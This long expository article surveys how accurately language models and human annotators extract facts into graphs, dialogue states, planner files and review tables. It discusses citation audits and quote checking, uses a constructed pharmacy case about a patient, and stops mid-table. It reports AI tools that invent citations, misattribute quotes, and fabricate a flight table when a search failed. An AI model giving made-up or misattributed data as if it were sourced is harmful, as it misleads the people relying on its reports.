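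Undoing a merge requires knowing where each triple came from. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes DualGraph, a program that searches the web and writes research reports. DualGraph merges nodes with equivalent or strongly overlapping meanings and moves their links to one node, but each link keeps the identifiers of its supporting evidence. Someone could use those identifiers to separate the Hales again. They would also have to delete every conclusion drawn from the merge, such as Tom's risk of kidney disease, and they could find those conclusions only if the software had recorded which facts each one rests on.

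### What audits of triples have found

Shi and colleagues checked all 6,014 triples that DualGraph had extracted at an early stage of 100 research tasks. They classified 2.4% as anomalous:

- 1.48% were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it.
- 0.65%, or about 39 triples, had no basis in the evidence.
- 0.27% had a reversed or subtly distorted meaning.

Shi and colleagues don't report who judged the triples, what instructions the judges had or how often they agreed, so the 2.4% figure could come from careful human readers or from another language model. Five people took part in another check in the same paper, but they reviewed a language model's scores for finished reports.

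The audit also covers less than it seems to. Before DualGraph builds its graph, a language model picks passages from each web page and summarises them, so a triple that faithfully repeated a mistaken summary might well have counted as correct. Nor does the figure account for facts the model missed or nodes it wrongly merged.

DualGraph can tolerate such errors because it uses the graph mainly to decide what to search for next, and writes its report from the collected evidence. Only seven anomalous triples had influenced a search before the system corrected them. A pharmacy that acted directly on its triples would not have this protection.

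Belova and colleagues report much worse results. They had Qwen3-32B extract triples from medical abstracts about diabetes, using a fixed set of relations. A language model then compared each triple with its source passage and accepted or rejected it. Qwen3-32B accepted only 40.2% of its own triples, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 49.1% of the same triples. For triples from Grok 4 Fast, a much larger model, the two judges accepted 79.4% and 73.3%.

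The judges had to reject any triple that was false or that added no new, medically meaningful information, so these figures don't mean that 60% of Qwen3-32B's triples were false. Gemini also often gave no clear verdict, which lowered the acceptance rate. For example, it rejected only 8.0% of Grok's triples but gave no clear verdict on another 18.7%.

In one comparison, the judges were told they could also accept generally true statements that the passage doesn't fully support. This should have raised the acceptance rate, but Gemini's rate for the Qwen3-32B graph fell from 49.1% to 44.3%, while the share without a verdict rose from 9.2% to 25.4%.

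The judges look even less reliable in a separate test of whether triples use their relations properly. Qwen3-32B labeled 31.4% of its own triples invalid, while a Gemini model labeled only 0.3% of them invalid. Qwen3-32B also rejected 34.7% of a set of triples from UMLS, an established medical vocabulary that Belova and colleagues treat as their gold standard. It probably rejects many acceptable triples, since otherwise about a third of the gold standard would be wrong. But the Gemini model seems too lenient, given how many malformed triples the paper lists. For example, Qwen3-32B linked obesity to diabetes with seven different relations, including "part_of", when only "associated_with" was valid.

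Belova and colleagues, who built a competing system called GraphMERT, conclude that people should avoid graphs made by language models in fields such as medicine and law. Their examples support caution, but the acceptance rates depend too much on the judge to justify a general ban.

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic. They had seven models extract triples from 17 papers on children's mental well-being, with no fixed list of relations, and GPT-4.1 scored the results from 0 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.83 for accuracy, and Llama-4-Maverick, an open Meta model, averaged 3.98. These averages can't be converted into error rates, because GPT-5.4's shortfall of 0.17 points could mean that 17% of the scored items lost one point each or that 3.4% lost all five.

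This is the only one of the three audits that reports checking its model judge's scores for triples against human assessments. Five experts assessed 249 triples, and the judge, GPT-4.1, matched their scores exactly in 81% of cases.

| Audit | Relations | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | model's own wording | not reported | 2.4% anomalous |
| Belova and colleagues | fixed medical list | two language models | 40.2% to 79.4% accepted, for Qwen3-32B and Grok 4 Fast |
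| Chen and colleagues | model's own wording | GPT-4.1, checked against five experts | accuracy of 3.98 to 4.83 out of 5 |

Besides the judges and the models, the choice of relations probably explains much of the difference. A model that can use the document's own words can make fewer kinds of mistakes than one that must choose between "has_component" and "cause_of". But the pharmacy's rules work only with relations the programmers know in advance. If the model extracts "reacted badly to" from one letter and "cannot tolerate" from another, a rule that matches "allergic to" misses both. The harsher test, with its fixed list of relations, is therefore more relevant for a system that reasons automatically over its graph.

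Free wording also produces fragmented graphs. In GPT-5.4's graph, the largest connected group contained only 0.4% of the nodes, so a program could rarely combine facts from different passages. Chen and colleagues then had the models split compound entities and add general concepts that link specific ones. The largest group's share rose from 0.4% to 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 15.9% to 73.2% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. All the models read the same text, so the conclusions a program can draw depend heavily on which model built the graph. Chen and colleagues warn that some links may be spurious and that models must avoid merging entities that only look alike.

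### Tracking a conversation

A running state has fewer entries than a graph, but they change. Researchers have studied this mostly in conversations with booking assistants, under the name dialogue state tracking. After each message from the user, which they call a turn, the software has to give the current value of every variable, such as the hotel's area or the number of guests. The standard measure is joint goal accuracy:

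joint goal accuracy = turns on which every variable is correct / all turns

The following constructed conversation has three variables, which are the drugs, the allergies and the collection day. The software misses the allergy in the second message and gets everything else right:

| Message | Correct state | Stored state | Correct turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin for Mrs Hale, please. She'll collect it on Friday. | amoxicillin; unknown; Friday | amoxicillin; unknown; Friday | yes |
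| Her daughter says penicillin once made her very ill. | amoxicillin; penicillin; Friday | amoxicillin; unknown; Friday | no |
| She'll come on Saturday instead. | amoxicillin; penicillin; Saturday | amoxicillin; unknown; Saturday | no |
| Please add ramipril. | amoxicillin and ramipril; penicillin; Saturday | amoxicillin and ramipril; unknown; Saturday | no |

The software made four of the five necessary updates, and 9 of the 12 stored values are correct, but joint goal accuracy is 25%. If it had missed only the last update, the score would be 75%. An uncorrected error on turn k of a conversation with T turns limits the score to (k − 1)/T.

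The error persists because the software reads only the newest message and the stored state, and later messages don't mention penicillin. Rereading the whole conversation on every turn would give the software another chance to detect the allergy, but it takes more computation and could lose a value that was previously correct.

Here, the stored value at least remains "unknown", which would prompt a careful pharmacy to ask. A missed update is harder to notice when the variable already has a value. If the software overlooks next month's laboratory report, Mrs Hale's recorded eGFR stays at 52, and without a stored date, the record doesn't show that the number is old.

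### When the correct states are wrong

Human annotators also make mistakes when they track the state of a conversation. The best-known test set, MultiWOZ, contains conversations about hotels, restaurants, attractions and similar services, and several teams have had to correct its reference answers. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019) lists five kinds of error in the original. Annotators had chosen the wrong variable, entered the same value for several variables, misspelled values, forgotten them, or entered them a turn or more late. In one conversation, the annotator recorded the user's request for Turkish food one turn late. The corrections in that version changed over 40% of turns, according to *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (2021).

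Many errors remained in MultiWOZ 2.1. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) changed the state for 17.3% of user messages, mostly to list the different ways a conversation had expressed the same value. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (2021) started again from version 2.1 and corrected more than 41% of turns, in 65% of conversations. The most common problems were missing values and a category labeled "Not Mentioned", which suggests values that nobody had mentioned. Human annotators therefore make the same two kinds of error as language models, omissions and hallucinated values.

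Version 2.4 corrected 41% of the turns, changing an average of 1.53 of the 30 variables in each. These changes affected only about 2% of the values across all turns.

A program that reproduced the states in MultiWOZ 2.4 perfectly would match version 2.1 on at most about 59% of turns, unless the scoring accepted different spellings of the same value. A program could score higher on version 2.1 by learning the annotators' habits, such as recording a value one turn late. Joint goal accuracy figures from different versions of MultiWOZ therefore aren't comparable.

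Better instructions may not fully solve the problem. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) attributes the inconsistencies to annotators interpreting the conversations differently, and notes that this can happen even when they try to follow the same rules. If a user says a cheap hotel "would be nice", one annotator may record a price range while another records nothing.

### Copying correct data incorrectly

A model can also corrupt facts that it received correctly. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Hoang (2026) tested this with a program that uses a language model to find flights. The search tool returned a correct list, and the model only had to present it as a table or as JSON. Over 200 trials, including some that bypassed the model, the three model-written formats had corruption rates of 11% to 13%. Departure times were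 wrong, names were shortened and rows were missing, but no error message appeared.

According to Hoang's later work, the scoring method gives a whole table zero if it has the wrong number of rows, even if every row in it is correct, so the 11% to 13% probably isn't the share of cells that the model altered. The rule is strict, but a missing row can matter to the user, for example when the table leaves out the best flight for a traveller.

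In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), Hoang followed the same kind of error through longer conversations. Users asked for a list of flights and then narrowed it down, for example to afternoon departures. Hoang compared two designs, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for both:

- *Rewriting:* the model receives the whole list, selects the flights itself and writes out the new table on every turn.
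- *Storage:* the list stays in the software's memory. The model only translates the request into filter settings, and an ordinary program selects and displays the rows.

The storage design got 92.3% of 339 turns entirely right, compared with 45.7% for the rewriting design. With partial credit for correct fields, the scores were much closer, at 98.2% and 82.7%.

The size of the table mattered far more than the length of the conversation. When Hoang cut the same lists to different lengths and asked the same question, the rewriting design's success rate fell from 83% with five rows to 6% with 100. The storage design made no errors in 93 runs. Stronger models handled longer tables, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro got only half its answers right with 198 rows. Newer models can probably handle more rows, as could a model that writes a program to filter them.

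Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 flights. When the user asked for afternoon departures, the model worked from its own shortened list and returned 45 flights, although only 11 were correct. All the flights were real, so checking each row against the airline's data would not have revealed the problem.

The rewriting design got 71.9% of turns wrong after an incorrect turn, compared with 31.4% after a correct one. Part of this difference probably arises because some conversations involve large tables throughout. Of the failures that could be traced, Hoang attributed 30% to values from an earlier faulty answer, and describes this as an upper bound. After an incorrect turn, the storage design got the next one right 95.7% of the time, because it always started again from the original list.

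In the worst case, the search never ran, so the model made up a plausible table and then filtered it for five more turns. This happened before Hoang fixed a prompt that had encouraged the model to invent data. When the search failed in the storage design, the user saw an empty table. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other agents, which accept faulty data from a tool when they first receive it and don't notice the problem before using it.

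Hoang works for AwardWise, the company that runs the travel agent, and the storage design is the company's own product. The correct answers came from the same filter program that the product uses, so a bug in that program would have counted only against the rewriting design. Hoang checked 99 of the failures by hand, which makes a large bias unlikely, but the study has no independent version of the filter.

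Even in the storage design, the model sometimes misunderstood the user, and 22 of its 26 incorrect turns involved the wrong filter settings. More importantly for extraction, storage preserves errors as well as correct values. The study treated the search service's flight records as correct, but if a model has misread Mrs Hale's eGFR, the storage design will return the wrong number on every later turn.

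### Describing a situation to a planner

Some systems, such as planners, need a complete starting state at once. A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Many planners use PDDL, a formal language in which one file defines the possible actions and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A language model can write the second file from a description in ordinary language.

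Suppose a hospital wants a robot to fetch insulin. The description says that the robot is at the counter, the insulin is in a locked fridge, the key is in the drawer and the insulin must go to the ward. The model writes this (leaving out the list of objects):

```
(:init (at robot counter)
       (in insulin fridge)
       (in key drawer))
(:goal (at insulin ward))
```

This is valid PDDL, and the planner finds a short plan in which the robot goes to the fridge, takes the insulin and carries it to the ward. But the model left out `(locked fridge)`. Standard PDDL treats any fact missing from the starting state as false, so the planner treats the fridge as unlocked. There is no null value to mark the fact as unknown and make the planner stop for clarification. The plan is correct for the situation in the file, but the real robot won't be able to open the fridge.

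Checking that the planner can solve the problem catches only some omissions. If the model had included the lock but omitted the key, the planner would have found no solution, and someone could have investigated. Leaving out the lock makes the problem easier, so the planner still finds a solution. Solvability is therefore a poor test for missing obstacles and hazards, which are often the facts that matter most for safety.

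A better test compares the file with a reference description of the same situation. The comparison has to allow for different names, since one correct file may call the fridge `fridge` and another `f1`. The benchmark Planetarium (2024) checks this way whether two planning problems are equivalent. Text2World (2025) tests whether models can write the file that defines the actions. An error in that file can be more serious because it affects every plan made with those actions, even if the starting state is right.

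## Can each value be traced to the right source?

To correct a false entry in a patient's file, someone has to find out which document it came from. Many extraction systems therefore return a source with each value, such as a page number, a quotation or a web address. But the source can be wrong even when the value is right. Suppose page 1 of the consultant's letter gives Mrs Hale's eGFR as 52, "down from 68 in March". The system's answer could then fall into any of four cases:

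| Value | Cited source | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | page 1 of the letter | right value, right source |
| 52 | page 2 of the letter, which covers her diet | right value, wrong source |
| 68 | "down from 68 in March", page 1 | wrong value, real passage |
| 52 | a laboratory report that doesn't exist | citation to nothing |

A correct value with the wrong source can still cause harm. For example, a pharmacist who looks for an eGFR on page 2 and doesn't find it there may delete the value. A wrong value cited to a real passage is harder to notice because the passage contains the number, so a hurried check would seem to confirm it. An invented document is usually the easiest error to detect, if someone tries to open it.

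A model may cite the wrong source for a correct value because it filled in the value from memory. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off, and all four could give a lot of correct information about current events in Canada. If a schema requires a source, a model that fills in a field from memory still has to cite something, and it may cite a page that merely covers the same subject.

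### Finding the page and finding the words

Zhang and colleagues scored grounding only on the benchmark documents for which they had verified locations. A system got credit for a field only if the value was correct and the evidence pointed to the right place. The page score required the system to identify the right page, and the word score also required it to draw a box around the value.

| System | Right page (F1) | Right words (F1) |
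|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 84.9% | 46.4% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic | 66.1% | 44.1% |
| LlamaExtract Cost-Effective | 64.2% | 40.4% |
| Extend Max Context | 48.9% | 25.1% |
| Datalab | 48.5% | 2.0% |
| Eight other systems | 0% | 0% |

Two boxes rarely coincide exactly, so the word score uses a measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU):

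IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

The IoU has to be at least 0.5, and the reference box fits tightly around a word or a few neighbouring words. Suppose the "52" in Mrs Hale's letter is 6 mm wide and all the boxes have the same height:

| System's box | Shared width | Combined width | IoU | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly around "52" | 6 mm | 6 mm | 1.00 | yes |
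| 2 mm too far right, cutting off part of the 5 | 4 mm | 8 mm | 0.50 | yes |
| around "eGFR is 52" | 6 mm | 18 mm | 0.33 | no |

A reviewer would probably prefer the box that includes the label "eGFR", but that box scores zero. Some of LlamaExtract's boxes were in the wrong place, and others were probably just too large or too small. Its 46.4% score doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show that LlamaExtract pointed to the wrong words more than half the time. Datalab's fall from 48.5% to 2.0% looks like a difference in box size, since a system that often found the right page is unlikely to miss the right words almost every time.

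On the whole collection, LlamaExtract's values had an F1 of 95.6%. If it did about as well on the documents with verified locations, its page score means that roughly one in nine of its correct values came with the wrong page or none.

Eight systems, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored zero because they returned no evidence. Their prompts asked only for the record, so the zeros don't measure how well they could cite a page if asked. A team could add a page number and a quotation to every field in its schema, but would have to test the result itself.

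LlamaIndex, which ran the benchmark, sells three of the six systems that scored above zero. For the scanned forms, one extraction system proposed all the boxes, and an annotator accepted, changed or redrew each one. If that system is also in the ranking, it had an advantage wherever the annotator accepted its box.

These scores also leave out blank fields, because there is nothing to draw a box around. If Mrs Hale's allergy field is null, the best evidence the software can store is a list of the pages the model read.

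### Misattribution in AI search and research tools

Most measurements of misattribution come from tests of tools that search the web and answer in prose. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight such tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

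The researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so the articles weren't hard to find. But some publishers block AI companies' software, and for their articles the right response was to decline to answer. ChatGPT never declined, although it got 134 articles wrong. The researchers ran each query only once and warn that the same prompts would probably produce different answers if run again.

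The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested more ordinary questions, such as whether Türkiye is in the EU. Journalists from 22 broadcasters reviewed 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 31% of the answers had a significant sourcing problem, such as no source at all or a claim that the cited page didn't support. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. An answer can contain many claims, so the share of claims with a bad source was probably lower.

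Some assistants improved in the BBC's own tests. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% in about six months, but Gemini's stayed at about 47%. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish repeat of the international study produced similar results.

Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots to list the five most important news events in Quebec and give the web address of an article for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, 311 of the 839 addresses led to an article, and only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary.

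Two audits examined individual citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program then fetched every cited page, and a language model compared the page with the claim. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

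The method probably exaggerates the problem. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. The researchers had checked only 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. For the relevance check, the judge received at most 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the claim check, the judge would have missed any support further down the page.

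The cited pages supported a much smaller share of claims when the models were allowed to search more. With a limit of two tool calls (searches and similar actions), the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims, but with a limit of 150 they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links worked and the pages were relevant at least 92% of the time at every limit, so the models kept finding suitable pages but more often cited them for facts they didn't contain. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, which is plausible, but their evidence comes from two models that have both since been succeeded by newer ones.

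Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested only whether the cited pages exist. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never saved the page. By this measure, ten models and research agents from 2025 or earlier invented 3% to 13% of their links. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but they could be too high, because a dead link to a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

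Invented links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests links, and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 5–16% to less than 1%. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. The result for GPT-5.1 is also unclear. The paper reports that 0.6% of its links were dead and 1.8% were invented, but every invented link should also be dead. A small model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

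### From cited prose to fields

These rates don't apply directly to records. In an ordinary extraction job, the software gives the model one document and can store that document's identity itself, so the model can't invent a web address. A field also holds a single value, whereas a sentence in a research report may combine facts from three pages but have only one citation at the end. Misattribution should therefore be rarer in records than in prose, but none of these audits scored records, so how much rarer is unknown.

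Some of the errors could occur with either web pages or letters. In the EBU's study, ChatGPT said President Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the cited article correctly attributed the words to a Ukrainian minister. Similarly, a model reading a letter about two people could attribute one person's allergy to the other. A model that receives 40 letters at once also has to choose among them, much as a research agent chooses among web pages. Onweller and colleagues' results on search limits are a reason to have the model read the letters one at a time.

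The audits are most relevant when software uses a model to find values on the web. If the pharmacy's purchasing system uses an AI search tool to look up the current price of a blood-pressure monitor, the model selects both the page and the price, and any of the errors above could affect the result.

### What quote checking proves

Software can check part of the evidence without another language model:

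1. The software converts the document to text and stores it with an identifier.
2. For each field, the model returns a value and a passage copied word for word from the document.
3. Ordinary code searches the stored text for the passage, ignoring differences in spaces and line breaks.
4. If the passage isn't there, the software rejects the value or asks the model again.

The code can also check that the value itself occurs in the passage. Some providers return the passage's location, so the code doesn't have to search for it. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, gives the position of the cited characters in the source.

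Suppose the letter about Mrs Hale reads: "Please supply amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day. She also takes ramipril 5 mg daily. Her eGFR is 52, down from 68 in March. Her daughter Ruth, who is allergic to aspirin, will collect the tablets." Quote checking gives these results for seven possible entries:

| Field | Value | Quoted passage | In the letter? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR | 52 | "Her eGFR is 52" | yes | yes |
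| eGFR | 68 | "down from 68 in March" | yes | no, it is out of date |
| amoxicillin dose | 5 mg | "takes ramipril 5 mg daily" | yes | no, it is the dose of another drug |
| allergies | aspirin | "is allergic to aspirin" | yes | no, it is Ruth's allergy |
| allergies | none | "no known allergies" | no | no, the model invented it |
| allergies | null | none | nothing to check | yes |
| eGFR | null | none | nothing to check | no, it is an omission |

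The check catches the invented "none", which was the most dangerous entry in the pharmacy's record. That alone makes it worth running, since it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it accepts three other wrong values. The check proves that the quoted passage occurs in the document and, if the code also looks for the value, that the value occurs in the passage. It can't prove that the passage answers the question in the field, concerns the right patient or is still current, because those facts depend on what the words mean.

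A short quotation can reverse the meaning of the text. If a letter reads "she denies any allergy to latex", the passage "allergy to latex" passes the code's check because it appears in the letter and contains the value "latex". Requiring a whole sentence makes this error easier for a reviewer to see, but the sentence would pass the check too. Very short passages such as "52" provide almost no evidence, because the same number may also be a house number or a ward.

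Converted PDFs often contain stray hyphens and broken lines, so an exact search rejects many genuine quotations. Developers may then accept passages that are merely similar, but a rule that requires 95% similarity would accept "amoxicillin 50 mg three times a day", a tenfold error in the dose, because it differs from the letter's wording by only one character in 36. It is safer to ignore spaces and line breaks but require every letter, digit and decimal point to match.

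Models sometimes alter quotations. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes in the EBU's study, 12% had significant problems with them. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", when her actual words were that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Searching the source for the exact quote would have caught this error, but it would have missed ChatGPT's misattribution of a quote about the minerals deal to Zelensky, because the wording matched the source. Rao and colleagues list quotations that don't appear on the cited page as a separate problem that still needs systematic study, so there is no good estimate of how many errors a quote check would catch.

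The check also misses text-recognition errors in scanned documents. The code searches the text produced by the recognition software, so if the software misread "52" as "82", a quotation containing "82" passes. Only someone who looks at the page image can find the mistake.

### Sources that conflict or copy one another

A value can have a perfectly good citation and still conflict with another document. Suppose the pharmacy holds three documents about Mrs Hale:

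| Document | eGFR | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| laboratory report, 2 May | 25 | the blood test |
| hospital letter, 3 May | 52 | the consultant, who swapped the digits when typing |
| care-home summary, 6 May | 52 | the hospital letter |

If the software counts documents, it will choose 52 by two to one. But the care home only copied the letter, so the summary adds no evidence. If two sources each have a 5% chance of being wrong and err independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If one copies the other, that chance stays at 5%, no matter how many more copies there are.

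Copies are common on the web, and AI search tools often cite them. In CJR's test, Perplexity Pro cited republished versions for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. Publishers lose credit and readers as a result, and in a database, a newspaper article and its copy on Yahoo News may look like two independent sources.

Readers also can't always reach the original source of a claim. In the EBU's study, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for a claim about Elon Musk. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and linked to an article behind a paywall, so a reader could confirm that the claim was on Wikipedia but not where it came from.

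Two sources can also disagree without either containing an error, because a fact has changed or applies only in some places. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 for its study *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The chatbots sometimes presented old figures as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. According to TRT Haber's news report on the study, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. An old government page would support the lower figure word for word.

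To keep such cases apart, a record has to store more than a value and a link. For the number in the hospital letter, the pharmacy might store this:

```
field:        eGFR
value:        52
patient:      Margaret Hale, with her patient number
measured on:  2 May
document:     hospital letter of 3 May, saved copy
location:     page 1, characters 212–225
passage:      "Her eGFR is 52"
origin:       laboratory report of 2 May
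```

The date of measurement matters because the date of the letter would make the number look newer than it is. The origin shows that the letter and the laboratory report describe the same blood test, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. Without the origin, the software might treat the difference as an improvement in Mrs Hale's kidney function.

Documents often omit the source of their information. Identical wording or a shared typing error suggests copying. A matching number alone doesn't, because two laboratories can both correctly report 52. If the source is unknown, the software should record that and not count the document as independent confirmation.

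The software should also keep conflicting values as separate entries, each with its own source, because a model that merges them removes the evidence of a conflict. How to choose between them depends on the field. For allergies, where a missing entry is worse than an extra one, the pharmacy can act on every entry. For an eGFR, it could prefer the laboratory's own report to any document that repeats the result, and ask the laboratory when two of its reports give different results for the same test.

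## How do models compare with people doing the same work?

The best evidence comparing models with people comes from medicine, because medical researchers have long measured their own extraction errors. In a systematic review, which gathers the studies on one question, people copy details such as patient numbers and outcomes from each paper into a table. A meta-analysis then combines the numbers into a single estimate. To guard against mistakes, a second person usually either extracts the same data independently or checks the first person's entries.

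### How often people make mistakes

Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only six studies that had measured human errors in reviews of medical treatments or compared ways to reduce them. Four of the results were:

| What researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries by people with different amounts of experience | about a quarter wrong or missing |
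| Eight studies that several reviews had all used | 8% to 42% errors, depending on the review and the outcome |
| 27 meta-analyses, with two trials checked in each | 63% had an error in at least one of the two trials |
| Reviews from one group at Cochrane, a network that publishes medical reviews | half contained an error |

The last two results count a whole meta-analysis or review as faulty after a single mistake, so they aren't comparable with a model's error rate per field. The first result is the closest match. Surprisingly, its median error rate barely varied with experience, staying between 24% and 28% at every level.

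In a test on 30 trials, two people working independently made fewer errors than one person whose work somebody else checked, but took 49 minutes longer on average. The size of the difference in errors is unclear from the paper by Mathes and colleagues, for which one of them extracted the data and another verified it. They call the 21.7% difference a "risk difference" in their text, which would mean percentage points, but a "relative difference" in their table, which would mean about a fifth.

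Some errors come from misunderstanding a number that the person copied correctly. A common one is confusing the standard deviation, which describes how much patients differ, with the standard error, which describes how uncertain their average is. In a group of 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. A reviewer who enters the standard error as the standard deviation makes the trial look ten times as precise as it is, and a meta-analysis that weights trials by the inverse of their variance would then give it about 100 times its proper weight.

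The errors in the Cochrane reviews changed the summary results but none of the conclusions, according to the researchers who checked them. Averaging over many trials protects a review from many small mistakes.

### A model's draft checked by a person

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared entries that Claude drafted and a person verified with entries produced entirely by people, in six ongoing systematic reviews. Adjudicators judged the entries for 9,341 data items from 63 studies without knowing which method had produced each one.

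| | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The method with Claude also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missing data was the most common error in both methods, which is why recall is so much lower than precision.

The advantage in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The published confidence intervals don't overlap, but they are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent. The items came from only 63 papers, and errors tend to cluster in difficult papers. The reference answers may also have slightly favored the human-only method, since *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the study's preprint, describes them as "enhanced human data extraction". It seems that the two methods were about equally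 accurate and that the one with Claude was faster.

The two methods gave the same answer for only 77.2% of the items and differed on the other 22.8%. Their error rates add up to 20.0%, so for at least 2.8% of the items, the answers differed but neither was counted as wrong. Two people can describe the same treatment in different detail, and Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether two answers matched required subjective judgment.

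A person corrected Claude's drafts in this experiment, so it doesn't measure how accurate Claude is by itself. It also used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, the newest of which dates from 2024. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a similar comparison planned with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials of treatments for children. It is a protocol, published in June before there were any results. The adjudicator will check only the items on which the two methods disagree, so mistakes that both make will go unnoticed.

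### Models without a reviewer

Elicit, a company that sells AI software for systematic reviews, makes a stronger claim. In its announcement, it cites a preprint of a randomized noninferiority trial in which the software's hallucination rate was 1.0% over 5,100 data points, the same as for experienced human reviewers. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Elicit doesn't state in the announcement who ran the trial, what the margin was or what counted as a hallucination, so the announcement doesn't establish that the result is independent. A hallucination rate also normally leaves out omissions, which were the main problem in Gartlehner and colleagues' study.

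Elicit reports 99.4% accuracy from a test by the German organisation VDI/VDE, with 1,502 correct extractions and 9 incorrect ones. The counts don't show how the test treated values the software missed. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025) found that Elicit was 81.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for human reviewers, using 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin disease. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two are equally accurate. *Data extractions using a large language model (Elicit) and human reviewers* concludes that people need to verify Elicit's output, particularly the description of a treatment and its effect.

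Newer general models do very well on a narrow task. In *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction*, Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues had four systems read studies of two urine tests for bladder cancer. For each dataset, a system had to return the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, or "Not derivable" if the paper didn't give all four. Each system read eleven datasets that had all four numbers and five that didn't, 20 times each.

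| System | All four numbers right | Numbers returned where there was no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 of 220 runs | 1 of 100 runs |
| MedNuggetizer | 213 of 220 | 0 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 208 of 220 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 201 of 220 | 0 of 100 |

One invented answer in 400 runs is a much better result than most models achieved in the PhantomFill experiment, where they often ignored the option to give no answer. The prompt here included exact instructions for when to use that option. But the 400 runs cover only five datasets from three papers, so they provide little evidence of how the systems would handle another paper with a different kind of gap.

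Four clinicians also extracted each dataset once. Each outcome was a correct answer, a correct "Not derivable" or an error. The clinicians' outcomes matched in 79.2% of comparisons, while those from repeated runs of the same system matched in 93.6% to 96.0%. This comparison favors the systems because it compares each model with itself but each clinician with three other people. It is evidence that models are more consistent than a group of people, but not that they are more accurate.

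### Where accuracy falls

Numerical results are harder to extract than descriptions of a study, for both people and models. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* reports that people's errors in pilot data were highest for numerical results. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites an error rate of up to 77% for outcomes.

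Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, measured the difference for three models from 2024, using 36 studies of treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

| Model | Background items without error | Outcome items without error |
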